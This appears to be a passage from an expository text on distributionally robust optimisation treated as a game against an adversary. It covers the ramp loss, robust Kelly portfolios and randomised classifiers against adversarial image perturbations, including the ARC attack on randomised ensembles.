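Suppose two points have prediction errors 0 and √2, so that r = 1, and let ‖θ‖∗ = 1 and δ = 0.2. With p = 2, nature keeps the first point fixed and moves the second by about 0.28, which gives a worst-case loss of 1.44. If nature can instead move each point by at most 0.2, the worst-case loss is about 1.32.

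For p = 2, minimising the worst-case loss is the same as minimising its square root, r + δ‖θ‖∗. If we measure nature's moves in the maximum norm, this is the square-root Lasso, a regression method that tends to set many weights to zero. Statisticians value it because they can choose a suitable penalty without knowing the noise level. Stefansson and colleagues extend this property to every p ≥ 2. With bounded features and Gaussian noise, a radius proportional to √(log d/n), where d is the number of features, makes the error on the training inputs shrink at least as fast as 1/√n. If the true weights are sparse and the features are not too correlated, the rate improves to 1/n.

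They also find the radius at which θ = 0, which predicts zero for every input, becomes optimal. For p = 2, this happens exactly when δ is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/(√n‖y‖₂), where the rows of X are the feature vectors. For a single data point with x = 1 and y = 1, the threshold is 1, which is the distance nature must move x to reach zero.

### Zero-one loss

A classifier's error rate is the average of the zero-one loss, which is 1 if the score s = yθ·x is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. Suppose p = 1 and nature cannot change labels. A misclassified point already has the maximum loss, so nature leaves it alone. For a correctly classified point, nature can pay λs to bring the score down to zero and gain 1, which is worthwhile if λs < 1. The Pasch–Hausdorff envelope is therefore

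L₁(s, λ) = min{1, max{0, 1 − λs}}.

This is the hinge function capped at 1, also called the ramp loss. Multiplying θ by a positive number does not change any classification, so if Θ contains all positive multiples of its members, the length of θ can take over the role of λ. The robust problem becomes

min over θ of { ε‖θ‖∗ + average of min{1, max{0, 1 − yθ·x}} }.

It differs from the support vector machine only in the cap. Ho-Nguyen and Wright first derived this formula in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020), and Shafiee and colleagues give a shorter derivation from the envelope. With a squared-distance cost, 1 − λs becomes 1 − λs² for positive scores, by the same reasoning.

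For a fixed classifier, nature's best response is to move correctly classified points to the boundary, starting with the nearest, until its budget ε runs out. Computing this response requires only sorting the points by their distance to the boundary. If the nearest point is at distance η and the budget is too small to move all the probability there, the error rate rises by ε/η.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright use this to show that, at small budgets, the robust classifier makes as few training errors as possible. Among the classifiers that achieve this, it has the largest distance η to its nearest correctly classified point. But finding a linear classifier with the fewest training errors is NP-hard in general. Mixed-integer programming can find the global optimum, but only for training sets of limited size.

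### What "efficient" covers

The reduction to one dimension makes nature's response to a given θ easy to compute for any ordinary L. Gradient descent can then approach the robust decision if Θ is convex and L is convex, as the squared and logistic losses are. If L is nonconvex, the minimisation over θ can have several local minima, as in phase retrieval, and the reduction does not remove them.

Take one feature and a budget of 0.1. Let 70% of the data have yx = 1 and 30% have yx = −1, so no linear classifier without an intercept can fit everything. The robust objective is

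0.1|θ| + 0.7 min{1, max{0, 1 − θ}} + 0.3 min{1, max{0, 1 + θ}}.

The objective peaks at 1 when θ = 0 and has two local minima, 0.4 at θ = 1 and 0.8 at θ = −1. Gradient descent with small steps ends at the minimum on the side where it starts. If it starts from a negative θ, it returns a classifier with a worst-case error rate of 80%, when 40% is possible. Without the cap, the objective would be convex, with its only minimum at θ = 1.

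The poor solution, θ = −1, is not part of an equilibrium. Nature's best response to it moves 0.1 of the probability from the correctly classified group to the origin. The decision-maker could then reduce the error rate from 80% to 30% by switching to θ = 1.

Suppose gradient descent reaches a point where the derivatives in θ and λ are both zero, with λ positive and a unique best move for every data point. The resulting distribution Q uses exactly the budget and is nature's best response to θ, so nature cannot gain by changing it. By the envelope theorem, the gradient in θ equals that of the expected loss under Q, so the decision-maker cannot gain to first order from a small change in θ. If L is convex, large changes cannot help either, and (θ, Q) is an equilibrium. If L is not convex, a distant θ may do better, as in the example.

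Even the global minimum need not belong to an equilibrium, although it does in the example. Nature responds to θ = 1 by moving 0.1 of the larger group to zero, and no other classifier then has an error rate below 40%. In other games with zero-one loss, an equilibrium exists only if the decision-maker can choose a classifier at random.

### Experiments with the capped hinge

Ho-Nguyen and Wright tested how often local minima cause problems. They smoothed the corners of the ramp loss, replaced the norm penalty with a squared norm, and minimised the result with nonlinear conjugate gradient, a faster method related to gradient descent. The features came from three symmetric distributions, and the sign of the first feature determined the label, so a linear classifier could separate the classes perfectly.

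For each distribution and number of features, they generated ten datasets and started the method from 20 random points on each. They tried training set sizes of 100, 200, 400 and so on to find the approximate size at which all 20 runs agreed on every dataset.

| Distribution of the features | 5 features | 10 features | 20 features | 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal variances | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
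| Normal, unequal variances | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Laplace | 1,600 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 12,800 |

Agreement among 20 runs suggests a single minimum but does not prove it, since the runs could miss a local minimum that attracts few starting points. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove a related result for the unsmoothed ramp loss with a squared-norm penalty. If the feature distribution is continuous and the same in every direction, and a hyperplane through the origin determines the labels, the objective has only one stationary point, which is the global minimum and gives the correct hyperplane. The theorem concerns the full distribution instead of a finite sample, so it is consistent with the runs agreeing once the datasets were large enough. It does not cover the 70–30 example because no hyperplane separates the labels there.

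In a further experiment, Ho-Nguyen and Wright used 10,000 training points with ten features and corrupted about 5%, 10% or 15% of them. They changed the labels of these points from +1 to −1 and moved the points farther into the positive side. They measured errors on 100,000 clean test points, averaging over 20 datasets per setting. As the corruption increased, test error rose sharply with the hinge loss but stayed much more stable with the ramp loss.

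The difference comes from the cap on the ramp loss. A mislabelled point far from the boundary adds at most 1 to the ramp loss, but its hinge loss grows with its distance, so a few such points can tilt a classifier trained with the hinge loss. The test especially favours the ramp loss because the corruption pushes mislabelled points outward. The game also offers no guarantee against this kind of corruption, because nature cannot change labels in it.

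## Choosing a portfolio when the transport cost is nonconvex

The previous section combined losses of any shape with a norm-based transport cost. The last experiment in *Nash Equilibria, Regularization, and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* reverses the roles, with a convex loss and a nonconvex cost. The decision-maker is an investor who divides wealth among d assets every month. The decision θ lists the share in each asset, and the data point z lists the assets' total returns, so zᵢ = 1.05 means that asset i gained 5%. The investor's wealth is multiplied by θ·z, and the loss is

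ℓ(θ, z) = −log(θ·z).

The logarithm appears because wealth after many months is a product of monthly factors, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If the monthly returns are independent draws from one distribution, the portfolio with the highest expected logarithm, rebalanced to the same shares every month, outgrows any other strategy in the long run with probability 1. This is the Kelly portfolio, named after John Kelly, who introduced the idea in 1956 for repeated bets. But the investor doesn't know the distribution, and a portfolio chosen from a few years of returns tends to overfit them.

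### Why a Wasserstein ball fails

Suppose there are two assets, both with a reference return of 1, and the transport cost is the total absolute change in the returns. Moving both returns to zero has a transport cost of 2 per unit of probability, so a budget of 0.01 lets nature wipe out both assets with probability 0.5%. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so every portfolio then has an infinite expected loss. Requiring returns to be positive does not help, because nature can still move the returns as close to zero as it likes with the same probability. The existence theorem requires some decision to have a finite worst-case loss, and here none does. Since every portfolio has the same infinite worst-case loss, the investor cannot use it to choose between them.

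*Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling* (Sun and Boyd, 2018) avoids the problem by fixing a finite list of possible outcomes. Nature can only shift probability between these outcomes, which it does by solving a linear program. It therefore cannot include a crash worse than any on the list, a limitation that *Wasserstein-Kelly Portfolios* (Li, 2023) criticises.

Shafiee and colleagues change the cost instead. For positive returns, they set

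c(z, ẑ) = Σᵢ |log(zᵢ/ẑᵢ)|.

Halving a return costs log 2, about 0.69, whatever its starting value. Each further halving adds the same cost, so reducing a return to zero would cost an infinite amount. The cost is nonconvex because raising a return from 1 to 4 costs 1.39, but raising it only halfway, to 2.5, costs 0.92, more than half as much.

### Two assets by hand

Let both reference returns be 1 again, with a budget of ε = 0.2. Nature can lower one return to e^(−0.2), about 0.82, or both to e^(−0.1), about 0.90.

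| Shares in the two assets | Loss if nature lowers only the first | Loss if nature lowers both equally |
|---|---|---|
| All in the first | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.136 | 0.100 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.095 | 0.100 |

An investor who holds one asset can lose ε, because nature uses its whole budget on that asset. If the investor holds equal shares of two assets, the worst loss is ε/2, because nature has to lower both.

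This pair of strategies is an equilibrium. If both assets have the same return, every portfolio has that return too, so the investor cannot reduce the loss by changing the shares. To see that nature cannot raise it, note that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For equal shares, this gives

−log((z₁ + z₂)/2) ≤ −(log z₁ + log z₂)/2 ≤ c(z, ẑ)/2.

Averaging over any distribution within the budget gives an expected loss of at most ε/2.

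Nature has other equilibrium strategies. It could leave the returns unchanged with probability 90% and lower both to e^(−1), about 0.37, with probability 10%. The transport cost is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and every portfolio again has an expected loss of 0.1. A rarer and deeper crash could give the same cost and expected loss.

### Which existence conditions hold

The conditions on the decision-maker's side hold because the possible portfolios form a closed, bounded and convex set, and the loss is convex and continuous in θ. The worst-case loss is finite because one unit of transport cost raises the loss by at most one unit. The min-max and max-min values are therefore equal, and a robust portfolio exists.

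The growth condition on nature's side fails because the loss and the cost both grow in proportion to the logarithm when all returns shrink together towards zero. As the crashes in the two-asset example become rarer and deeper, the distributions converge weakly to the reference distribution. Their expected loss stays at 0.1, while the expected loss under the reference distribution is 0. The expected loss is therefore not upper semicontinuous, so the general theorem does not guarantee a least favourable distribution.

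A Nash equilibrium still exists when the reference distribution has finitely many data points. Let rᵢ = log zᵢ, the log-return of asset i. The transport cost becomes Σᵢ |rᵢ − r̂ᵢ|, an ordinary 1-norm, and the loss becomes −log(Σᵢ θᵢ e^(rᵢ)), which is concave in r. Nature can therefore move all the probability from one data point to its average log-returns without lowering the expected loss or raising the transport cost. This means nature only needs to choose one shift per data point, with a limit on the average size of the shifts. The possible shifts form a closed and bounded set, and the loss is continuous in them, so some choice attains the max-min value.

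In this form, the problem is a special case of Li's model, which puts a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of log-returns. Li prefers log-returns partly because finance usually models prices that way. With log-returns, the problem becomes a finite convex program, so the cost is nonconvex here because we measure returns on the ordinary scale. The direct algorithm of Chen and colleagues also needs a cost that is convex in the data point. Log-returns make the cost convex, but the loss then grows as fast as the cost, as it did for the support vector machine.

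### A convex problem for any transport cost

Theorem 3.8(i) of Shafiee and colleagues does not need the change of variables. It covers any loss of the form L(θ·z), where L is convex and lower semicontinuous, with almost any transport cost. Its proof uses John Toland's duality for nonconvex optimisation.

A convex function is the highest of all the straight lines that never rise above it. In symbols,

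L(s) = max over γ of { γs − L*(γ) },

where γ is the slope of a line and L*(γ), the conjugate of L, determines its height. Substituting this into the c-transform gives two maximisations, one over z and one over γ. Their order does not matter, so

ℓ_c(θ, λ, ẑ) = max over γ of { max over z of [γ θ·z − λc(z, ẑ)] − L*(γ) }.

For fixed γ and z, the expression is affine in θ and λ. A maximum of affine functions is convex, so the c-transform is jointly convex in θ and λ. The transport cost is just a coefficient of λ, so the investor's problem is convex even when the cost is not convex in z.

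We reached the same conclusion in the first section for any loss that is convex in θ. The duality also makes nature's response easier to compute. A linear function replaces the loss in the inner maximisation, so if the cost is a sum over the coordinates of z, nature can treat each coordinate separately. Only the search over the single number γ remains.

### Nature cuts the largest holdings

For the logarithmic loss, the straight lines are tangents with negative slopes. Writing a for −γ,

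−log s = max over a > 0 of { 1 + log a − as },

and the best a is 1/s. Let uᵢ = θᵢẑᵢ be the value of holding i under the reference returns. For a given a, nature chooses the final value of each holding to minimise a times that value plus λ times the cost of the change. It never raises a holding. It leaves holdings worth at most λ/a alone and cuts larger ones to exactly λ/a.

At the best a, the portfolio's final value is 1/a, so nature cuts holdings until none makes up more than a fraction λ of the portfolio. Lowering an asset's log-return by a small amount increases the loss by that amount times the asset's share of the portfolio, and it adds λ times that amount in transport cost. Nature therefore gains as long as the share exceeds λ, which gives the same limit.

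The shares of n holdings add up to 1, so they cannot all be below 1/n. If λ is less than 1/n, nature can go on cutting forever and the c-transform is infinite. If λ is at least 1/n, a sorting rule finds nature's response:

1. Sort the holdings from smallest to largest.
2. Suppose nature leaves the k smallest alone and cuts the other d − k to a share λ each. The final portfolio is then worth (the sum of the k smallest)/(1 − (d − k)λ).
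3. Use the largest k for which the k-th holding is at most a fraction λ of that final value.

In an example with λ = 0.4, three assets have reference returns of 1 and holdings of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If nature cut only the first holding to a 40% share, the portfolio would be worth 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and the second holding would make up 45% of it. Nature therefore cuts both to 40% shares, which leaves the third with 20%. The final portfolio is worth 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, with holdings of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

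The rule shows why the robust investor diversifies. Nature attacks the largest positions first, and it must incur a higher transport cost to reduce the value of a diversified portfolio.

### Choosing the step size

As in the previous section, the envelope theorem gives the gradients. The gradient in θ is the gradient of the ordinary loss at nature's returns z*, and the gradient in λ is ε − c(z*, ẑ). The objective is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, but it can be slow or unstable because the gradient may change very quickly.

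For example, suppose that in one month the first asset keeps 1% of its value and the second keeps all of it. Let q be the share in the second asset, and let λ = 1, so that nature does not change any holding. As q rises from 0 to 0.5, the slope of the loss in q goes from −99 to about −2, and the curvature falls from about 9,800 to about 4. A fixed step must be below about 0.0002 to be safe near q = 0, which is about 2,500 times smaller than it needs to be near q = 0.5.

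Shafiee and colleagues therefore use the adaptive Golden Ratio Algorithm, which Malitsky (2018), in *Golden Ratio Algorithms for Variational Inequalities*, designed for a class of problems that includes both convex minimisation and convex-concave games. Write x for the pair (θ, λ), G(x) for the gradient, and η for the step size. One version of the algorithm repeats

- ηₖ = min{ (10/9)ηₖ₋₁, (9/(16ηₖ₋₂)) ‖xₖ − xₖ₋₁‖²/‖G(xₖ) − G(xₖ₋₁)‖², η_max }
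- x̄ₖ = (xₖ + 2x̄ₖ₋₁)/3
- xₖ₊₁ = the projection of x̄ₖ − ηₖG(xₖ) onto the feasible set.

The second term in the first line estimates the local curvature from the last two gradients. If the curvature is a constant K, this term leaves a step size of 3/(4K) unchanged. The step size can shrink immediately but grows by at most a ninth per iteration. In the example, it would need about 75 iterations to grow from the value suited to q = 0 to the value suited to q = 0.5. The second line starts each step from a running average of past points.

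This method needs only one new gradient per iteration, whereas many adaptive methods try several step sizes. It also does not require a single bound on the curvature over the whole feasible set. Malitsky acknowledges that specialised minimisation methods have better guarantees when such a bound exists, but those guarantees do not hold without one.

After k iterations, the average of the points, weighted by their step sizes, has a value within M/(η₁ + … + ηₖ) of the optimal value, where M is a constant. The step sizes stay above some positive number, so getting within δ of the optimal value takes on the order of 1/δ iterations. Sharp curvature still slows the method because it makes the steps small.

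Malitsky's theorem assumes a closed feasible set, but the condition λ ≥ 1/n does not give one. With two assets, λ = ½ is feasible for any positive holding in the second asset, but not when that holding is zero. Requiring a small minimum holding in every asset would make the set closed.

The golden ratio, about 1.618, determined the weights in the original fixed-step version. *Beyond the Golden Ratio for Variational Inequality Algorithms* (Alacaoglu and Malitsky, 2022) later showed that larger steps also work, which removed the link to the golden ratio. It also removed the maximum step η_max from the adaptive version.

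Li's convex program is an alternative to the gradient method for choosing the portfolio. With 100 samples and ten assets, it has 1,000 auxiliary variables, while the gradient method optimizes over ten portfolio weights and one dual variable. The gradient formulas also apply to continuous reference distributions, but Shafiee and colleagues give their 1/δ guarantee only for discrete ones.

### Simulated and real returns

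Shafiee and colleagues tested the robust portfolio on ten assets, with returns simulated from a lognormal distribution whose mean and covariance they estimated from 600 months of returns on ten US industry portfolios. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 100 months of training data, computed portfolios for budgets from 0.0001 to 1, and evaluated them on a million further draws. The table compares the non-robust portfolio with the robust one at ε = 0.01.

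| Portfolio | Average monthly return | Average Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust (ε = 0) | 0.85% | 0.20 |
| Robust (ε = 0.01) | 0.90% | 0.25 |

The Sharpe ratio is an investment's average return, usually minus a risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of the return. If these ratios use raw returns, the standard deviations are roughly 4.3% and 3.6%, so lower volatility accounts for most of the improvement. The robust portfolio's expected loss also varied much less from one training sample to another.

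Robustness increased the average return here, although it reduced average profit in the inventory experiments. The non-robust shop in those experiments had enough data to find nearly the best order. In the portfolio experiment, 100 months of data are too few to estimate how ten assets will perform, so the non-robust portfolio is far from the best one and robustness helps on average. An investor with only those 100 months would still have to choose ε without seeing the test results.

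Li tested the log-return model on real prices, using a 2-Wasserstein ball. In each of 1,000 repetitions, Li picked ten S&P 500 stocks at random, fitted the portfolios to daily returns from 2019, and followed them from January 2020 to February 2023. The robust portfolios did better than the Kelly portfolio on return, volatility, Sharpe ratio, largest fall from a peak and final value. All the repetitions cover the same three years, which included the early 2020 market crash, so they provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent histories would.

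Li also found that the robust portfolio approaches equal shares in all assets as the radius grows. With the logarithmic cost of Shafiee and colleagues, equal shares become optimal at a finite budget. Suppose the budget is large enough for nature to lower every asset's return to that of the month's worst asset, in every month of the data. Nature can then use any remaining budget to lower all returns together, so every portfolio performs the same. With equal shares, each unit of transport cost raises the loss by at most 1/d relative to the average of the reference log-returns, so nature has no better strategy. Equal shares and nature's strategy therefore form an equilibrium, as in the two-asset example.

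If ten assets beat the month's worst by 4 percentage points on average, the required budget is about 10 × 0.04 = 0.4. The largest budgets in the simulation would then give equal shares. The equal-share portfolio, which needs no data, is therefore a natural benchmark for both experiments, but Li's test compares the robust portfolios only with the Kelly portfolio.

### Why the loss and the cost may not both be nonconvex

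Shafiee and colleagues say that gradient methods can handle a nonconvex loss or a nonconvex transport cost, "but not both at the same time". For losses that depend on the score θ·z, they give two ways to reduce nature's problem to a search over one number, and each requires one of the two functions to be well behaved.

The reduction in this section needs a convex loss because it replaces the loss with straight lines that never rise above it. For the zero-one loss, the only such lines are horizontal and no higher than 0. The formula would therefore give a c-transform of 0, which is wrong because nature can increase the loss by turning correct classifications into errors.

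The reduction in the previous section works for any loss but needs a norm-based transport cost, for which the lowest-cost way to change the score is to move in one fixed direction. With a general cost, finding the lowest-cost way can be NP-hard. Suppose altering each feature has a fixed cost, and nature can then change that feature by up to a fixed amount. To flip a classification, nature has to find the lowest-cost set of features whose combined effect is large enough, which is a version of the knapsack problem.

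With a convex loss, the same fees cause no difficulty. For a given slope γ, nature can decide separately for each feature, altering it exactly when the resulting change in the score, multiplied by |γ|, exceeds λ times the fee.

The decision-maker's minimisation over θ and λ remains convex even when the transport cost is nonconvex. A nonconvex loss, however, can create poor local minima, as the capped hinge loss did.

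Nature's problem remains easy to solve in some cases with both kinds. With the logarithmic cost and any function of the portfolio's value as the loss, nature still reduces that value at the lowest transport cost by cutting the largest holdings to a common level, and increases it at the lowest transport cost by raising only the largest holding. Nature could then search over the portfolio's final value, which is again a single number.

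## Classifiers judged by error rate: no equilibrium without randomisation

Suppose nature can move an input to either of two places, a or b, but cannot change its label. The decision-maker has two classifiers. Classifier f₁ errs only at a, and f₂ errs only at b.

| Error | Nature moves the input to a | Nature moves the input to b |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier f₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier f₂ | 0 | 1 |

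If the decision-maker commits to one classifier, nature moves the input to where that classifier errs, so the min-max value is 1. If nature commits first and puts probability q on a, then f₁ errs with probability q and f₂ with probability 1 − q. The decision-maker picks the classifier with the smaller error, so nature can guarantee an error of at most ½. If the decision-maker instead chooses between the classifiers by tossing a fair coin, the error is ½ wherever the input goes, which matches what nature can guarantee. The coin toss and nature's even split between a and b therefore form an equilibrium.

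In the earlier games with convex losses, the decision-maker never needed to randomise, because the average of several decisions did at least as well as a random choice among them. This argument fails for error rates, because they are not convex in the classifier's parameters.

Randomising by coin toss helps only if nature must move before the toss and gets only one attempt. An attacker who can resubmit the same input gets a new toss each time, and so needs two attempts on average to succeed.

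### A limit on every move

Researchers who study adversarial examples usually let nature move every input by up to a fixed distance ε. In the earlier section on linear predictors, the limit was on the average transport cost over all the data. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) express the fixed limit as a transport cost that is zero if a move covers at most ε and keeps the label, and infinite otherwise. They prove that the resulting ambiguity set is convex and compact. Against a fixed classifier, nature can treat each input separately, and the worst-case error rate is the share of inputs that can be misclassified after a move of at most ε.

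This game can have an equilibrium in which the decision-maker does not randomise. Let half of the inputs have the label +1 and follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The other half have the label −1 and follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and the same variance. Nature can move each input by at most ε = 0.5. It shifts every input by 0.5 towards the other class, which brings the means to 0.5 and −0.5. The best classifier still has its boundary at 0, with an error rate of 30.9%. Nature cannot increase this error rate, because every input that is still classified correctly started more than 0.5 from the boundary.

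### No equilibrium when moves carry a fee

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, call such an equilibrium trivial, because nature moves even inputs whose classification it cannot change. They therefore penalise nature for moving inputs, by either λ times the probability moved or λ times the average distance moved, with λ between 0 and 1. In their game, the decision-maker may use the sign of any continuous function as a classifier, both classes can occur anywhere in the input space, and nature sends each input to a single place. They prove that this game has no equilibrium when both players are deterministic.

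The normal distributions above show why. With a penalty of λ = 0.3 per unit of probability moved, nature moves only the inputs whose classification it can flip. It sends the +1 inputs between 0 and 0.5 just across the boundary, and does the same to the −1 inputs between −0.5 and 0. The strip from 0 to 0.5 then contains only −1 inputs, and the strip from −0.5 to 0 contains only +1 inputs. The decision-maker can cut the error rate from 30.9% to 6.7% by swapping its predictions in the two strips, which gives nature a reason to change its attack. For any classifier, nature's best response removes the correctly classified inputs next to the boundary in this way, so the classifier is never a best response to the attack.

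Pinot and colleagues conclude that the max-min value is strictly below the min-max value, which means that an attack designed to work on every classifier is always weaker than one tailored to a known classifier. The absence of an equilibrium does not prove this by itself, because the two values can be equal even when no equilibrium exists, as in the earlier example of escaping mass.

Their second theorem compares any classifier h₁ with a mixture of h₁ and h₂, where h₂ is the best classifier against nature's best attack on h₁. If the decision-maker uses h₁ with a probability α that is below 1 but greater than both λ and 1 − λ, and h₂ otherwise, the mixture has a strictly lower worst-case loss than h₁ alone, after subtracting the penalties nature incurs.

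The condition on α protects the mixture from new attacks. An attack that fools only h₂ succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is less than the penalty λ, so it is not worthwhile for nature. Attacks on h₁ remain worthwhile but now succeed less often. The argument requires λ > 0, because α must approach 1 as λ approaches 0, and no value of α satisfies the condition when λ = 0.

In the example, let h₁ have its boundary at 0, let h₂ be the classifier with the swapped strips, and let α = 0.8.

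| Classifier | Worst-case loss with a fee of 0.3 | Worst-case error rate without a fee |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ alone | 0.264 | 30.9% |
| h₁ with probability 0.8, h₂ with probability 0.2 | 0.215 | 31.7% |

The mixture wins when nature is penalised for moving inputs but loses otherwise, because without the penalty nature also moves the +1 inputs between 0.5 and 1. h₁ classifies these inputs correctly wherever nature moves them, but h₂ does not.

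### Equal values once the classifier may randomise

Meunier and colleagues drop the penalty and let both players randomise. Nature already could, because it chooses a distribution. The decision-maker now chooses a probability distribution μ over the parameters θ and draws a classifier from it.

Their opening example has inputs on a line. Half of the probability is at 0 with the label −1, and a quarter is at each of −1 and 1 with the label +1. Nature can move each input by up to 1. Classifier f₁ predicts +1 only to the left of −½, and f₂ predicts +1 only to the right of ½. Either classifier alone has a worst-case error rate of 1. If a fair coin toss chooses between them, nature can still move all the +1 inputs to 0, where both classifiers err, but it can make only one of them err on each −1 input. The worst-case error rate falls to ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾. If nature also splits the −1 inputs evenly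 between −1 and 1, neither classifier does better than ¾, so these strategies form an equilibrium.

The general theorem assumes that the loss is bounded, nonnegative and upper semicontinuous in the data, and that closed balls in the input space are compact. The error rate meets the conditions on the loss if the classifier's score is continuous in the input and a score of exactly zero counts as an error. Under these assumptions, the min-max and max-min values are equal, and nature has a strategy that attains the max-min value. If some mixture μ attains the min-max value, the game has an equilibrium.

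The proof is short because randomising makes the expected loss linear in μ as well as in Q. The set of all mixtures is convex, and the ambiguity set is convex and compact. A minimax theorem by Ky Fan therefore applies, since it requires only one of the two sets to be compact. The loss need not be convex in θ, because the decision-maker keeps the random choice instead of averaging the decisions as in the convex games.

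Randomising does not help the decision-maker when nature moves first, because for any mixture of classifiers, some single classifier does at least as well against a known distribution. The max-min value is therefore the same with or without randomisation, and the duality gap of the deterministic game equals the largest reduction in worst-case error rate that randomising can achieve.

A best mixture exists if Θ is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in θ. The error rate can easily violate the second condition. Suppose half of the probability is at 0 with the label +1, the rest is spread evenly over the interval from 2ε to 2ε + 1 with the label −1, and the classifier predicts +1 to the left of a threshold θ. As θ falls towards ε, the worst-case error rate falls towards 0, but at θ = ε nature can move the +1 inputs onto the threshold, where they count as errors. Every threshold has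 a positive worst-case error rate, so every mixture does too, and so none is best. The players can still get as close to an equilibrium as they like. With finitely many classifiers, an exact equilibrium exists.

Replacing the error rate with a convex loss would restore deterministic equilibria when Θ is convex. But Meunier and colleagues cite proofs that no convex loss is a reliable substitute for the error rate under attack, so a classifier that is optimal for the convex loss may still have a higher worst-case error rate than necessary.

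### Computing the mixture

For a fixed list of L classifiers, the decision-maker chooses only L probabilities, and the worst-case loss is convex in them. Meunier and colleagues' first algorithm takes projected subgradient steps against nature's best responses, like the algorithm for stock orders. The subgradient is the list of the L classifiers' losses under nature's best response to the current mixture.

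After T rounds, the best mixture found is within 2δ + 2M√L/√T of the optimum, where M is the largest possible loss and δ is the error in the measured losses. With ten classifiers judged by error rate, reducing the second term to 0.01 takes 400,000 rounds.

Attacking a single linear classifier is easy, but nature's best response to a mixture is the move that makes the largest share of the classifiers misclassify, and finding it is NP-hard in general. The second algorithm avoids this search by sampling points within reach of each input and replacing the maximum loss with a smooth average that gives most weight to the points with the highest loss. The objective is then smooth and convex in the mixture probabilities, and an accelerated gradient method approaches its minimum at the rate 1/T², where T is the number of steps.

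Reducing the amount of smoothing, τ, brings the average closer to the true maximum, but the bound on the sampling error grows like e^(M/τ). With M = 1 and τ = 0.001, the value used in the image experiments, this factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

In a two-dimensional test with ten random linear classifiers, the best mixture had a lower worst-case error rate than the best single classifier when ε exceeded 2. One class was centred at the origin, and the other formed two groups centred 3 units from it on opposite sides, as in the example on the line.

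For images, Meunier and colleagues trained the networks and the probabilities of choosing them together, alternating updates to each. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, accuracy under attack rose from 45.6% with one ResNet-18 to 47.2% with four. Each accuracy is the better of two runs, so the 1.6-point difference is modest evidence that using more networks helps. Training four networks took about twelve times as long as ordinary adversarial training. The theorem does not cover this procedure, because it is a heuristic that also changes the networks.

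### A defence and the attack that broke it

Pinot and colleagues had reported a much larger gain. Their defence, Boosted Adversarial Training, combines an adversarially trained network with a second network trained normally on adversarial examples made for the first. For each input, it uses the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for the first network alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the accuracies were 0.40 and 0.26.

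The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that increases a smooth loss, then projects it back into the permitted range. Pinot and colleagues adapted it to the mixture by averaging over the two networks, weighted by their exact probabilities, so random sampling could not distort the gradient.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this kind of averaging can miss successful attacks. Suppose f₁ errs if nature moves an input more than 0.8 to the right, f₂ errs if nature moves it more than 0.8 upwards, and nature can move it a distance of at most 1. The gradient of the average loss points diagonally. A diagonal move of length 1 goes only 0.71 to the right and 0.71 upwards, so it fools neither classifier. A move of 1 straight to the right would fool f₁ and produce an error half the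 time.

More steps or random restarts would not help, because the attack already maximises the average logistic loss, which is 0.65 for the diagonal move and only 0.58 for the move to the right. This is the wrong function to maximise because it leads the attack to compromise between two classifiers, when concentrating on one would produce a higher error rate.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, called ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each, it estimates the direction of the shortest path across the decision boundary, adds a step in that direction to the current change to the input, and keeps the result only if the mixture's accuracy does not rise. If all the classifiers are linear and initially correct, ARC is certain to find a successful attack when one exists, though not necessarily the most damaging one.

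They rebuilt the defence with several networks and datasets. The table gives accuracy when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Dataset and network | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Randomised pair, averaged PGD | Randomised pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
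| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

In every row, the pair appears far more robust than the single network under the old attack but is less robust under the new one. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities and measured accuracy with ARC, using the adversarially trained network alone was always best.

Simple arithmetic also casts doubt on the originally reported accuracy of 0.55 under attack. Nature can fool the adversarially trained network on at least 58% of the CIFAR-10 images. The other network had no adversarial training of its own, and Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, put its worst-case error rate at 100%. Nature can therefore attack the first network where that works and the second everywhere else. The mixture's error rate is then at least 0.8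 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.42, or about 0.55, so its accuracy under attack can be at most about 0.45.

Meunier and colleagues also computed their attacks from the average loss, so their smaller gain may be an overestimate too.

### When a coin toss between two classifiers helps

The 2023 paper by Dbouk and Shanbhag gives an exact rule for two classifiers. Let e₁ and e₂ be their worst-case error rates. Let r be the share of inputs on which nature can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same move. If r is greater than the difference between e₁ and e₂, a fair coin toss is the best mixture, with a worst-case error rate of

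(e₁ + e₂ − r)/2.

Otherwise the decision-maker should use the better classifier alone.

To see why, let α be the probability of using f₁. An input on which nature must choose which classifier to fool contributes max{α, 1 − α} to the worst-case error. Every other input contributes a linear function of α. The total is therefore linear on each side of α = ½, so its minimum is at α = 0, ½ or 1.

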